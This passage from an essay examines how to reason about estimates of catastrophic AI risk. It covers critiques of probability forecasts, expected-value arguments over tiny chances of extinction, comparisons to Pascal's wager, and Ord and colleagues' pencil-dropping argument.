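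This assumes that the legislator knows how much each measure would reduce the danger, which can't be worked out from an overall probability. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed a related problem. We could calculate the chance of an asteroid strike assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI forecasters have to assume something about how hard companies and governments will work on safety, and they seldom say what. A forecaster might give 2% because she expects strict laws, so her estimate wouldn't show that the laws are unnecessary.

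### Tiny chances of enormous losses

When we multiply a probability by the size of the loss, a large enough loss can outweigh everything else. A one in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 expected deaths. But extinction would also prevent every future life. If 10 million billion people would otherwise have lived, the same chance amounts to 10 million expected lives lost, and preventing extinction would seem more urgent than most of the world's present problems.

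Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The problem with such reasoning is that anyone can invent a danger, claim it would cause a large enough loss, and demand money. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning, but has also never met anyone who fully lives by it.

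Ord and colleagues faced the same problem, because their formula never puts a risk at exactly zero. A critic could ask whether it forbids dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do so, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel out. They don't obviously cancel for AI, because many researchers can describe a way in which building it might end in disaster. But people also disagree about which precautions would help, and a precaution that is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it offers no protection on balance.

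Most estimates in the AI dispute are too high for Pascal's wager to be a good comparison. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people, and people routinely insure their houses against much smaller chances of fire. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk would have drastic implications for policy, but they reject those implications because they think nobody has shown that the 1% is more than a guess.
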